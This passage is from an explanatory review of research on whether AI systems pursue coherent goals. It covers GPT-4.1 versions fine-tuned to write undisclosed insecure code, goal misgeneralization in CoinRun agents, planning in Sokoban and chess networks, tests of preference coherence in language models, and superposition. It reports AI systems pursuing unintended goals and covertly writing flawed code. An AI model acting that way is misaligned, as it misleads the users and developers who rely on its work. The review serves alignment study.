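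Graham and colleagues found much more contradiction in versions of GPT-4.1 trained further on narrow material. When asked 20 times to describe itself, the ordinary GPT-4.1 took the same position every time. A version trained to write insecure code without mentioning the flaws gave five incompatible accounts of its identity. Across all the questions, its answers varied as much as if they were split evenly among about 2.4 positions. That version also scored 16 percentage points lower on a mathematics test, so reduced ability may explain some of the contradictions, but other inconsistent versions scored no lower on that test.

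These versions have the same basic network as GPT-4.1 but new tendencies that conflict with its old ones. Graham and colleagues suggest that the original model's safe tendencies remain active and mix with the harmful ones, which would explain why some answers give noble reasons for bad behaviour. This fits the hot mess hypothesis. But how a model acquires a tendency also seems to matter. Versions trained only on politically slanted answers about economics were less consistent than GPT-4.1. When the researchers mixed the slanted answers with an equal number of ordinary ones, consistency returned to the original level. They ran only a few such trials, but if the mixed versions kept their slant, a model can gain a new tendency without becoming less consistent.

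## Small networks trained to optimise, plan or pursue a goal

When a language model answers a question wrongly, it is hard to tell whether the model was pursuing some other aim or just made a mistake. Small networks make this easier to study because the researcher chooses the goal, controls everything the network learns from, and can train several versions that differ only in size. But a result about a network with a few million parameters may not hold for a network thousands of times larger.

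### A network that imitates an optimiser

Hägele and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to copy a simple optimiser. The optimiser looks for the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function of four variables:

f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b)

Here b is the lowest point, and the matrix A sets how sharply the bowl curves in each direction. A has a condition number of 50, so the bowl is long and narrow, curving 50 times as sharply in its steepest direction as in its shallowest.

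A two-variable example shows why this is awkward. The function ½(50x² + y²) is lowest at (0, 0). At (1, 1), the direction of steepest descent is almost parallel to the x-axis, so a step of length 0.005 reduces x by 0.0050 and y by only 0.0001. The optimiser brings x close to 0 first, then slowly reduces y.

The experiment had four stages:

1. The optimiser started from 20,000 random points around the minimum and took 4,096 steps from each, every step 0.005 long and in the steepest direction. This gave about 80 million pairs of a position and the step taken from it.
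2. Software wrote each pair as a string of digits and signs. The number 0.5, for example, became +150000: a sign, a power of ten and five digits.
3. Transformers with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters learned to predict these strings one character at a time, much as a language model predicts text.
4. Each trained model then ran on its own outputs from 4,096 starting points. It predicted a step, software added the step to the position, and the model received the new position. After 2,048 steps, the researchers compared the final positions with the true minimum.

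The models trained only on positions that the optimiser had reached, but in the test they had to continue from positions that their own mistakes had led to.

Larger models predicted the steps more accurately and ended with less error. Their bias fell much faster with size than their variance did, so error-incoherence (the share of error that comes from variance) rose, and variance made up most of the remaining error.

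Error-incoherence also rose during each run. It levelled off sooner in the smaller models because they lost the correct path and got stuck, which reduced their variance.

### What the remaining variance measures

In the language-model experiments, variance came from asking the same question repeatedly. These small models always chose the most probable character, so a second run from the same starting point would have followed the same path. Their variance therefore seems to measure how the final positions differed between starting points, which isn't consistency across runs in the usual sense.

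A model can have high error-incoherence while pursuing the right target every time. Suppose the lowest point is at 0 and half the runs start on each side of it. One model ends at 0.5 wherever it starts, so its squared bias is 0.25, its variance is 0 and its error-incoherence is 0. Another model always moves toward 0 but stops 0.1 short, at −0.1 or 0.1 depending on which side it started. Its average final position is 0, so its squared bias is 0. Its variance is 0.01, which makes its error-incoherence 1, even though it ends much closer to the lowest point than the first model.

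The original optimiser may have contributed some of this variance. Since all its steps are 0.005 long, it generally can't stop exactly at the minimum and keeps stepping over it. A perfect copy would do the same and finish in slightly different places, which would matter if the largest models came within a step or so of the minimum.

Larger models seem to have been more persistent within a run. When Hägele and colleagues plotted the paths of different models from one starting point, the larger models followed the optimiser's path for longer, and the largest matched it almost perfectly. The plot is only an illustration from one starting point, but it is consistent with the fall in total error.

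### Whether the small models had a wrong goal

Hägele and colleagues designed the experiment to test whether models, as they grow, learn the right objective before or after they become effective optimisers. Bias fell faster than variance, so they conclude that models learn the right objective before they learn to maintain long, coherent sequences of actions. If advanced AI developed in the same order, its failures would mostly come from pursuing the intended goal inconsistently.

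One critic replied that the small models were biased because they lacked ability. A network of 47,000 parameters that gets stuck halfway along the valley isn't trying to reach the place where it stops. The critic concluded that the result provides almost no evidence about superintelligent systems, where the worry is that a system will be able to do what people want but aim at something else.

A commenter defended the result as real evidence but doubted that the test was a particularly good one. The commenter argued that a capable system with a wrong goal should fail in the same way each time, because it can achieve that goal and seldom gains by acting randomly. A system that picked a new goal at random would have to keep track of its choice, or it would switch goals from day to day and achieve little. The commenter took scattered errors as some evidence against the idea that AI systems become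 capable before they acquire the right goals, but thought a fair summary would call that evidence extremely weak.

The critic has the stronger case, because the models had no rival goal to learn. They were trained on a single function with a single lowest point, b, and their only input was their current position. Without any information about the function, a model could learn to go to b but not to find the lowest point of whatever function it was given. To find out which goal a network has learned, researchers need to train it where two goals agree and then test it where they conflict.

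### The agent that ran past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues ran this kind of test in CoinRun, a simple video game (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. It earns 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, so "go right" earned the same reward as "get the coin".

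The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It was using its abilities to pursue an unintended goal.

How often the agent gets the coin is a misleading measure, because an agent running right will often hit it by accident. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin 59.13 per cent of the time, and a baseline agent got it 55.50 per cent of the time. The small difference might only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it.

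In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh and Nguyen (2024) found signs that such an agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin at all. They wanted the agent to ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. With methods that relied on its internal state, the agent asked only after it had made a mistake, perhaps because it did not register a misplaced coin as unfamiliar.

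The CoinRun agent clearly shows that a trained system can fail in an orderly way. If it runs past the same coin every time it replays a level, all its error on that level is bias rather than variance. It also behaves persistently within a run and adapts to new obstacles on the way to the wall.

Langosco and colleagues also checked a formal version of this claim in a small grid world. They calculated the probability that a system was heading for some goal, rather than following fixed responses with no goal, by comparing how well each explanation predicted its path. The probability was 0.9999 for a path to the place where the goal used to be. It was 0.0674 for a path from a system that had memorised a route and got stuck when its starting point moved.

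In other games, agents learned different substitutes for the intended goal. When an agent that had learned to reach a yellow line in a maze had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Another agent earned points for opening chests, which required keys. It trained where keys were scarce, so when keys became plentiful, it went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chests. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in its on-screen inventory.

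More varied training greatly reduced the problem. Placing the coin randomly in 2 per cent of CoinRun's training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins placed anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could find coins elsewhere in the level too.

These experiments compare training conditions, not network sizes, so they don't show whether larger networks are more or less prone to the problem. Developers train language models on a far wider range of tasks, which should remove many simple shortcuts like "go right". But Langosco and colleagues point out that complex environments also contain many more stand-ins for the intended goal, and developers can't vary features they haven't noticed.

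### An actor and a critic with different targets

The CoinRun agent behaved as though it had one goal, but was less unified internally. It learned by the actor-critic method, in which an actor chooses moves and a critic estimates future reward. The critic's estimates rose near the end wall, whether or not a coin was there.

Langosco and colleagues then made the wall permeable. The critic gave its highest estimates when the agent was just to the left of the wall, so an agent guided by the critic would have stayed there. But the agent ran straight through all 114 times it reached the wall. The actor had learned to go right and the critic to value the wall, but neither had learned to value the coin.

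This disagreement between the actor and the critic did not make the agent look less purposeful, because only the actor controls behaviour after training. If training had continued with the permeable wall, the critic's estimates would have begun to change the actor. An agent's parts can therefore be in conflict without this showing in its behaviour until circumstances change.

### Plans inside a Sokoban player

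Running to the right doesn't require a plan, and Langosco and colleagues say their work does not demonstrate a learned optimiser. The puzzle game Sokoban is a better test for one. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a walled grid but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that had learned the box-pushing game Sokoban by trial and error, without a built-in simulator or search procedure. Probes were trained to predict from the network's internal activity whether a box would later leave each square, and in which direction. The simplest probes had only 160 parameters and were given the activity for one square at a time, so they had little capacity to work out a plan themselves. They did much better than probes given only the board.

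Together, the predictions for all the squares formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the network replaced some that turned out to be blocked. The plan improved when the network was made to wait five steps before moving.

A probe can find information that a network doesn't use, so Bush and colleagues also tried to change the network's plan. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and the network normally took the short one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to squares on the short route and its pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. An attempt counted as a success if the network solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random patterns of similar strength.

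| Layer changed | Player took the long route | Random control | Box took the long route | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The network therefore uses these internal plans to choose its actions. The plans emerged during training at about the same time as its ability to benefit from extra computing time.

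In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues examined a similar network with 1.29 million parameters. Their probe predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90 per cent accuracy. They could force the network into a worse plan, but when they stopped interfering, it usually formed a better one and followed it. This recovery is strong evidence of goal-directedness.

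The same network sometimes walked in circles at the start of a level, which gave it time to compute before it made a push it couldn't undo. Its plan changed 60 per cent faster while it was circling than at other times, so the circling wasn't poor persistence, even though it looked like it.

### How the network settles on one plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism. The network has 96 channels, each a grid of numbers matching the board, and 59 of them store parts of future paths. Erasing what these 59 channels carried from one step to the next cut the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still cut it by 41.3 per cent, so the difference wasn't only due to there being more path channels.

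The researchers also built a level with two equally good routes for a box, one going down then right and the other right then down. Both routes were active in the network at first. Channels for different directions suppress one another at the same square, so the slightly stronger route soon shut down the other. When they removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active.

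The argument that larger systems are less unified relies on the number of possible conflicts growing faster than the number of parts. Training this network produced competing plans, but also a general way of choosing between them. Only the channels for moves due soon suppress one another. Separate long-term channels can store a later move through the same square, so the network doesn't have to abandon one box's route to move another.

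Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that this network is a learned optimiser that pursues goals. Its internal scores differ slightly from its training reward, which deducted 0.1 points for each step, because the scores don't account for the length of a path. The network still usually takes the shorter route because that route connects to the target first, and the researchers could exploit this to make it take the longer one.

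Whether the network counts as an optimiser depends on how search is defined. In 2024, the team concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and choose the one with the highest predicted value. The later work found competing paths and a mechanism that selects between them, but selecting the path that connects first is a crude way of comparing plans.

There is little evidence about the effect of network size. The 2024 study found similar results in a smaller version of the network, with one recurrent layer instead of three, and also found a plan that influenced behaviour in a network of a different design. Learned planning therefore isn't limited to one network, but two comparisons can't show whether plans become more or less unified as networks grow.

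### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a strong chess program whose neural network can suggest a move directly from the position on the board. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), by Erik Jenner and colleagues, tested whether that network considers future moves. They used puzzles with one best line of play and activation patching, which replaces part of a network's internal activity with activity from another input. Replacing the activity at squares where pieces would land on later moves had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of move. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares different lines.

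*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found evidence that a chess network considers several possible sequences of moves and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How it looked ahead varied greatly between positions. This suggests a mixture of planning and habit, as the theory of learned search would predict for a large network trained on a great many positions.

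A network's look-ahead can also conflict with its learned priors, which are its general expectations about which moves are good. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the look-ahead tests on puzzles whose solutions the network finds and then "forgets", to learn whether look-ahead fails or something else overrides it. It concludes that the priors override it. The Sokoban network's competing routes both led to the same goal, whereas here the priors can stop the network from playing the right move it has found. Someone who judged the network only by its moves would wrongly conclude that it had failed to look ahead.

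## Tests of whether language models' preferences fit one utility function

Researchers can ask a language model what it prefers, which they can't do with a network that only plays Sokoban or chess. If the model's answers fit a single utility function, its preferences are coherent in the sense used by the utility theorems. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 tested this. Some found orderly preferences that become more orderly as models improve, while others found widespread inconsistency. All of these studies mainly test preference coherence and provide little evidence about whether a model sticks to a task during a run.

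### Five hundred outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, drew up 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time and asked which they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented each pair in both orders and recorded how often a model chose each outcome. Because 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, they used an algorithm to select the pairs likely to be most informative.

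They then fitted a Thurstonian model to the answers. This treats the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a bell curve with its own mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is:

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) ÷ √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose a parrot, a kayak and a kettle have mean utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, each with a variance of 0.5. The formula gives a Φ(0.5), or 69 per cent, chance that a language model chooses the parrot over the kayak, and the same chance that it chooses the kayak over the kettle. The chance that it chooses the parrot over the kettle is Φ(1), or 84 per cent. If the model kept the first two preferences but usually chose the kettle over the parrot, no means and variances could fit all three results.

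The fitted utilities of larger models more accurately predicted preferences that had been left out of the fitting. Larger models were also more decisive, and their preferences rarely formed cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of randomly chosen triples were cyclic, compared with the 25 per cent expected if each choice were a coin toss. Mazeika and colleagues describe these as trends with scale, but they mostly plot them against MMLU scores, which are a more direct measure of ability than of size.

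The formula can fit well even when a model's choices vary between runs. In the example, the language model picks the kayak over the parrot in 31 per cent of runs, and the formula still fits perfectly. The test shows only whether a model's average choices form a ranking.

### Gambles, means to an end and free choices

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem requires consistent preferences over lotteries as well as guaranteed outcomes, so Mazeika and colleagues also asked models about lotteries, such as a 50 per cent chance of $100 and a 50 per cent chance of nothing. As models improved, the utility they gave a lottery came closer to the expected utility of its outcomes. The same happened when models had to supply the probabilities themselves. For example, the researchers compared the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election with the utilities of individual candidates winning.

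Another test used 20 scenarios in which two starting situations could lead to either of two endings with different probabilities. In larger models, the utility of a starting situation more closely matched the value of the endings it was likely to lead to. The match disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities. This suggests that the utilities depended on the likely effects of each situation, and not just on how pleasant it sounded.

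Mazeika and colleagues also trained simple probes to predict each outcome's utility from a network's internal activity. In larger models, the probes explained the choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. Each probe worked from one outcome at a time, so it couldn't just detect which of two options the model was about to choose. But the probes only read the activity, so unlike Bush and colleagues' interventions on the Sokoban network, they can't show that the network uses the information they extract.

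The researchers tested whether the utilities predicted free-form answers by asking questions such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time, so the utilities and the free-form answers are related, though on many questions the models named something else.

Fitted utilities can also conflict with a model's answers to direct questions. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, but Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny preferring one country's people over another's. The measure only compares choices between outcomes, so it doesn't count such a denial as incoherence.

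### Ladders of improving outcomes

The fitted utility function is a list of 500 separate entries, so it doesn't determine how a model should rate a new outcome. A person with coherent values should be more predictable than that. For example, someone who prefers a mediocre generator to a kayak should also prefer an excellent generator to the kayak.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, built a test on this idea. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to turn outcomes from the earlier study into ladders of seven versions, from least to most desirable, with the original in the middle. 100 ladders remained after human reviewers asked for revisions and GPT-5.5 checked the order of the rungs. They then paired each rung with the same 30 alternatives, 20 times each, and switched the order of the two options in half of the trials.

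This produces 3,000 curves per model, one for each combination of ladder and alternative. A curve passes the strict monotonicity test if the win rate never falls from one rung to the next.

| Model | Curves that pass, reasoning off | Curves that pass, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
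| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

The average across all 16 configurations of models and settings was 59.5 per cent. GPT-5.4-Mini did better than the larger GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning, so Ajayi and colleagues reject the claim that coherence emerges from scale. They conjecture that distillation, in which developers train a small model on a larger one's output, may make the small model's values more coherent. They also conclude that reasoning matters more than size. That holds within the GPT-5.4 family, but GLM-4.5-Hybrid did worse with reasoning on.

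When choosing between two rungs of the same ladder, the models picked the higher one 97.3 per cent of the time on average. The inconsistency appeared when they compared the rungs with something else.

### How a coherent model could fail the strict test

A curve fails if it falls at any of its six steps. If each step had an independent 8 per cent chance of a fall, about 60 per cent of curves would pass, which is close to the average result. GPT-5.4's pass rate of 41.3 per cent without reasoning corresponds to about a 14 per cent chance of a fall per step.

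Sampling noise could cause many such falls. For example, a model's true chance of choosing the ladder outcome might rise from 35 per cent on the lowest rung to 65 per cent on the highest, in steps of 5 points. If a researcher estimated each chance from 20 independent answers, the measured win rate would fall at about 32 per cent of steps. Only about 4 per cent of the curves would pass, even though the model's preferences were perfectly ordered.

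Ajayi and colleagues set the temperature to 0, which should remove most of this randomness. But always taking the most probable answer also magnifies small differences in probability. If a change in wording lowers the probability of "A" from 51 to 49 per cent, the answer switches. A curve can therefore show a large fall even when both answers had nearly equal probability.

A fall in the win rate also doesn't always reveal a circular preference. If the rate drops from 95 to 90 per cent, the model still usually prefers both rungs to the alternative. Its preferences are circular only if it prefers the alternative to the better rung but prefers the worse rung to the alternative.

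The strict test can also be too lenient. A flat curve passes, so a model that always chose the ladder outcome, however bad its rung, would score 100 per cent. The average curves for Opus 4.6 were notably flat, which may help explain its high score.

Ajayi and colleagues used three softer measures to show how much order remained:

- They found the never-falling curve closest to each measured curve. Its average R², a measure of fit that is 1 when the fit is perfect, was 0.93.
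- A statistical test for an ordered trend gave a significant result for 77.2 per cent of the curves. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the lowest share, 58.0 per cent, despite having the highest strict score.
- They used the rung number and the identity of the alternative to predict choices that they had held back. Given one trial that the ladder outcome won and one that it lost, the predictions rated the winning trial as more likely 91.8 per cent of the time. The figure was 66.4 per cent when they shuffled the rung numbers.

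Together these measures suggest that the models' preferences usually move in the right direction but are imprecise. Ajayi and colleagues think this doesn't amount to coherent values. They argue that the failures cluster in contested subjects such as religion and personal freedom, and so aren't general imprecision. The evidence for this is thin, because only one of the 100 ladders was about religion and three were about personal freedom.

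### Choosing a task and then doing it

In both studies, the models chose between imaginary outcomes, and their answers had no consequences. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, instead gave 20 models a choice between two tasks and required them to start the one they chose. The tasks were questions from Quora, realistic jobs from 44 occupations, or shorter and longer versions of the same exercise.

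More capable models had fewer circular preferences among the questions (the frequency of cycles correlated at −0.67 with a general index of capability). They also had stronger preferences among both the questions and the jobs.

Some of the cycles came from position bias, a tendency to favour whichever option appears first or second. The researchers randomised the order, so a model that always picked the first option would in effect choose at random, and a quarter of its triples would form cycles. When Wang and colleagues excluded the models with strong position bias, the correlation weakened to −0.60 for questions and to −0.25 for jobs, and the jobs result could easily be due to chance.

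They prefer to keep the models that are biased by the order of the options, because intransitive choices are incoherent whatever causes them. This is reasonable if the concern is exploitation, since a trader who controlled the order could take advantage of the bias. It is less convincing as evidence about the hot mess hypothesis, because a weak model that picks the first option regardless of content isn't showing a conflict between many tendencies.

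The models also had preferences that their developers probably didn't intend. They were more likely to choose the shorter version of an exercise when the exercise was tedious, such as alphabetising words, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors, and this difference grew with capability. Nearly every model's favourite questions were designed to elicit the kind of abstract reflection that models write when given complete freedom. So although nobody counted how many tendencies each model had, capable models seem to acquire additional tendencies of their own while ranking their options more consistently, which is the opposite of what the hot mess hypothesis would suggest.

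### Prices that don't add up

A model can rank options consistently without being able to put consistent numbers on them. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models descriptions of a customer's tastes and asked for the most the customer would pay for a flight, apartment or hotel room. Separately, they showed the models two priced offers and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the customer indifferent between them.

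The two kinds of answer should agree. Suppose a model estimates that the customer would pay $200 for one room and $150 for another, and the listed prices are $120 and $100. The first room would leave the customer $80 better off and the second $50, so the second should need a $30 price cut to match the first.

Ford and colleagues asked each question 15 times and averaged the answers, so random variation between calls can't explain large disagreements. The two methods differed by more than sampling error in 41.7 to 87.5 per cent of comparisons, depending on the model. Even the best-fitting utility function typically differed from the average answers by 2 to 6 per cent of the listed price for flights and apartments, and by 19 to 45 per cent for hotels.

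The share of detected disagreements is a poor way to rank the models. Qwen 3.6 27B had the lowest share but the largest error on hotels. More variable answers make a real disagreement harder to detect, so a noisy model can look more consistent than a precise one.

The two methods clearly favoured different offers in only 2.1 to 12.5 per cent of comparisons, so most of the inconsistency was in the amounts, not the order. The models were estimating a customer's preferences, so they could have done badly at this task even with a perfectly coherent ranking of their own. Ford and colleagues didn't test people on the same questions, and people's stated prices also change with the wording.

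### Preferred outcomes that don't work as incentives

If a utility function describes what a model is trying to bring about, the model should work harder for outcomes with higher utility. Zhou and Ackerman tested this on seven models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026). They first repeated the forced-choice method with outcomes involving religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted held-out choices with 94.4 per cent mean accuracy, so the preferences were highly coherent by this standard.

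The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese texts into English. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. In each pair of entries, one was written for an outcome from the top third of that model's own ranking and the other for an outcome from the bottom third. Three language models judged which entry was better without seeing the promised outcomes.

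| Difference between the two prompts | How often the first entry won |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome or dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort or no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5% |

The prospect of preferred outcomes did not reliably change the quality of the models' work for any combination of model and task. Appeals for effort improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations, so the models could have done better and the judges could detect the improvement. Larger gaps in utility didn't help either. Allowing the models to reason before writing essays made no difference, and the prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better work than offering nothing.

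An agent that maximised its fitted utilities and believed the offer should have tried harder for the better prize. The models may not have believed the offer, but the last row of the table is some evidence that they did, because they wrote worse entries when winning would fund something harmful. However, Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, so the models may have reacted to the mention of harm without considering whether the money was real.

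Another possibility is that developers have trained models to do equally good work whatever the reward. Similarly, a conscientious translator works equally well for every charity, even though she prefers some and may donate to them. Zhou and Ackerman mention a similar pattern in an earlier study by Slama and colleagues, where models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on their performance.

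The experiment therefore shows that coherent choices are poor evidence of a goal that drives everything a model does. The preferences may still affect behaviour, but perhaps only when the model is choosing between options.

### Coherent beliefs

Maximising expected utility also requires coherent beliefs, because an agent has to combine its utilities with probabilities. Bayes' theorem says how those probabilities should change with new evidence. For two hypotheses, it can be written as:

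new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence under the first ÷ probability under the second)

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) tested models against this rule using the probabilities they gave to possible continuations of a text. For example, suppose a model assigns half as much probability to a speaker's favourite author being Jane Austen as to it being William Shakespeare. The speaker then mentions a preference for social observers, and the model assigns that remark four times as much probability if the speaker favours Austen than if the speaker favours Shakespeare. The odds of Austen over Shakespeare should then rise from 0.5 to 2.

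The researchers compared the logarithms of the expected and actual changes across 6,460 such cases. The correlation was higher in larger models, reaching 0.74 in the largest, which had nearly 15 billion parameters. Across five model families, this measure of coherence had a correlation of 0.91 with the logarithm of the parameter count. This is some of the most direct evidence in this area about size, because it uses parameter counts rather than test scores as a substitute for size.

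However, a correlation can be high even when the updates are much too small. In the example, if the odds rose only from 0.5 to 1, the change would be half the correct size on the logarithmic scale. A model that always made half the correct change would have a perfect correlation. Imran and colleagues found that every model changed its odds too little, typically making 30 to 50 per cent of the correct change. They tested only models that had not been further trained as assistants or agents, so the trend may not hold for the systems people use.

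The probability a model gives to a phrase may also have little to do with its decisions. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this connection with medical cases. They asked a model for the probability that a patient had a condition, then gave it the same case in a separate conversation and asked what it would do.

If the stated probability reflects all the model's information about the diagnosis, its actions should reveal nothing more. Suppose it gives 100 patients the same 30 per cent chance of being ill but recommends treatment for only half of them. If those patients turn out to be ill more often than the rest, the model used information that it left out of its estimate. Yamin and colleagues found such gaps, but they were small in the strongest models. The test's only assumption about the model's values is that they don't change with the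 details of each patient.

Two other studies suggest the same. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models decided whether to take on contracts they might fail to complete. Their decisions were approximately rational given the chances of success they reported. For example, if a contract pays $100 for success and costs $50 for failure, an agent maximising expected profit should accept whenever its chance of success is above one in three. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that the probabilities a model states are relatively good measures of the beliefs behind its behaviour, especially in highly capable models.

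### Why the studies disagree

The studies asked models to do different things and held them to different standards.

| Study | What the model did | What counted against coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | Chose between unrelated outcomes | Average choices that no ranking fits |
| Ajayi and colleagues | Compared slightly better and worse versions of an outcome with fixed alternatives | Any fall in the win rate as the outcome improved |
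| Wang and colleagues | Chose a task and started it | Three choices that form a circle |
| Ford and colleagues | Estimated a customer's valuations in dollars | Amounts that don't add up |
| Zhou and Ackerman | Wrote something to win a prize | Equally good work for preferred and dispreferred prizes |

Much of the conflict between the first two results could arise from how far apart the options were in utility. Suppose a model has a fixed utility for every outcome, but the wording of each question shifts its comparison by a random amount, typically about 0.1. If two outcomes are 1 unit apart, the wording will almost never change the answer. If they are only 0.05 apart, the model will choose the worse one about 31 per cent of the time. Unrelated outcomes are often far apart, so such a model would produce few cycles. It could still fail many ladder tests, because an alternative may be almost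 as good as several neighbouring rungs.

Dollar amounts are even harder to keep consistent. An error of 10 per cent in each estimate rarely changes which of two very different hotels ranks higher, but it is enough to stop the amounts adding up. The same model can therefore have a stable ranking of most outcomes, an unreliable ranking of similar ones and inconsistent prices.

The disagreement about capability is harder to dismiss. Llama 3.1 8B was the least capable of the 20 models Wang and colleagues tested, and GPT-5.4 was one of the two most capable. On the strict ladder test, Llama passed on 60.0 per cent of curves without reasoning, and GPT-5.4 passed on 58.6 per cent with reasoning. Greater capability seems to make a model's broad preferences more orderly without reliably making its finer judgements more precise.

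## Evidence from inside the networks

The preference tests evaluated models by their answers. Other researchers study activity inside a network, which comes closer to measuring representational complexity directly. Their results are mainly about internal unity, but some also concern consistency across runs.

### How researchers read a network's activity

As a language model processes text, each layer of the network produces a list of thousands of numbers called activations. We can treat the list as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. Many concepts correspond to directions in that space. For example, the further the point lies in an "angry customer" direction, the more strongly the network represents an angry customer.

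Researchers can find these directions with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the activations by combining a few directions at a time from a very long list. They look at the texts that activate a direction most strongly and try to name what those texts have in common. They then steer the model by adding the direction to its activations, or subtracting it, to see whether the model's behaviour changes as they would expect from the name.

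These methods can miss a lot. Researchers choose the length of the autoencoder's list in advance, so it isn't a count of the network's features. The list also doesn't show how the features interact, which is one of the two parts of representational complexity. Steering reveals effects only on behaviours that someone has thought to test.

### More features than neurons

A network can store more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage et al. (2022) point out that large language models contain information about little-known people, who presumably outnumber the models' neurons.

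Suppose a shop agent's network has only two neurons, so its activations are points on a plane. The network has to store three features: an angry customer, a late supplier and an empty shelf. It can give each feature an arrow of length 1, with the arrows 120 degrees apart. It reads a feature by measuring how far the activations lie along that feature's arrow.

| Features present | Angry customer | Late supplier | Empty shelf |
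|---|---|---|---|
| Angry customer only | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Angry customer and late supplier | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the network treats negative readings as zero, it makes no mistakes when only one feature is present. When two are present, it reads each at half strength. When all three are present, the arrows cancel out and it detects nothing.

Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely occur together. If two features each appear independently in 1 per cent of texts, about 2 per cent of texts contain exactly one of them and 0.01 per cent contain both. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) uses this reasoning to explain why rarer features overlap more. It adds that small test networks seem to avoid overlaps between features that often appear together.

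Interference of this kind could disturb an agent's behaviour in unusual situations, such as when many things go wrong at once. But the same input produces the same activations, so the agent would tend to repeat the same mistake. Interference would make runs differ only if it made two responses almost equally likely, so that random sampling of words determined which one the agent gave.

Larger networks may suffer less interference because they have more room. Two random directions in a space of m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so a typical overlap is about 0.1 with 100 dimensions and 0.01 with 10,000. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) argues that, when superposition is strong, a network's prediction error should fall in proportion to 1/m for this reason. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, reports a fitted exponent of 0.91 for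 openly available language models, close to the theoretical value of 1. According to the review, this match doesn't establish that interference causes the error throughout the network.

A larger network may also have more features active at once. If k other features are active and their overlaps are random, they typically disturb the reading of a feature by about √(k/m), where m is the number of dimensions. Ten active features in 1,000 dimensions give a disturbance of 0.1, and so do 40 in 4,000. Greater size therefore reduces interference only if the number of active features grows more slowly than the number of dimensions. The reduction may also be uneven. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* proposes an arrangement in which important features overlap little with others, while the remaining features can overlap heavily. Common behaviour could then be less affected by interference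 as networks grow, while rare tendencies continued to interfere.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

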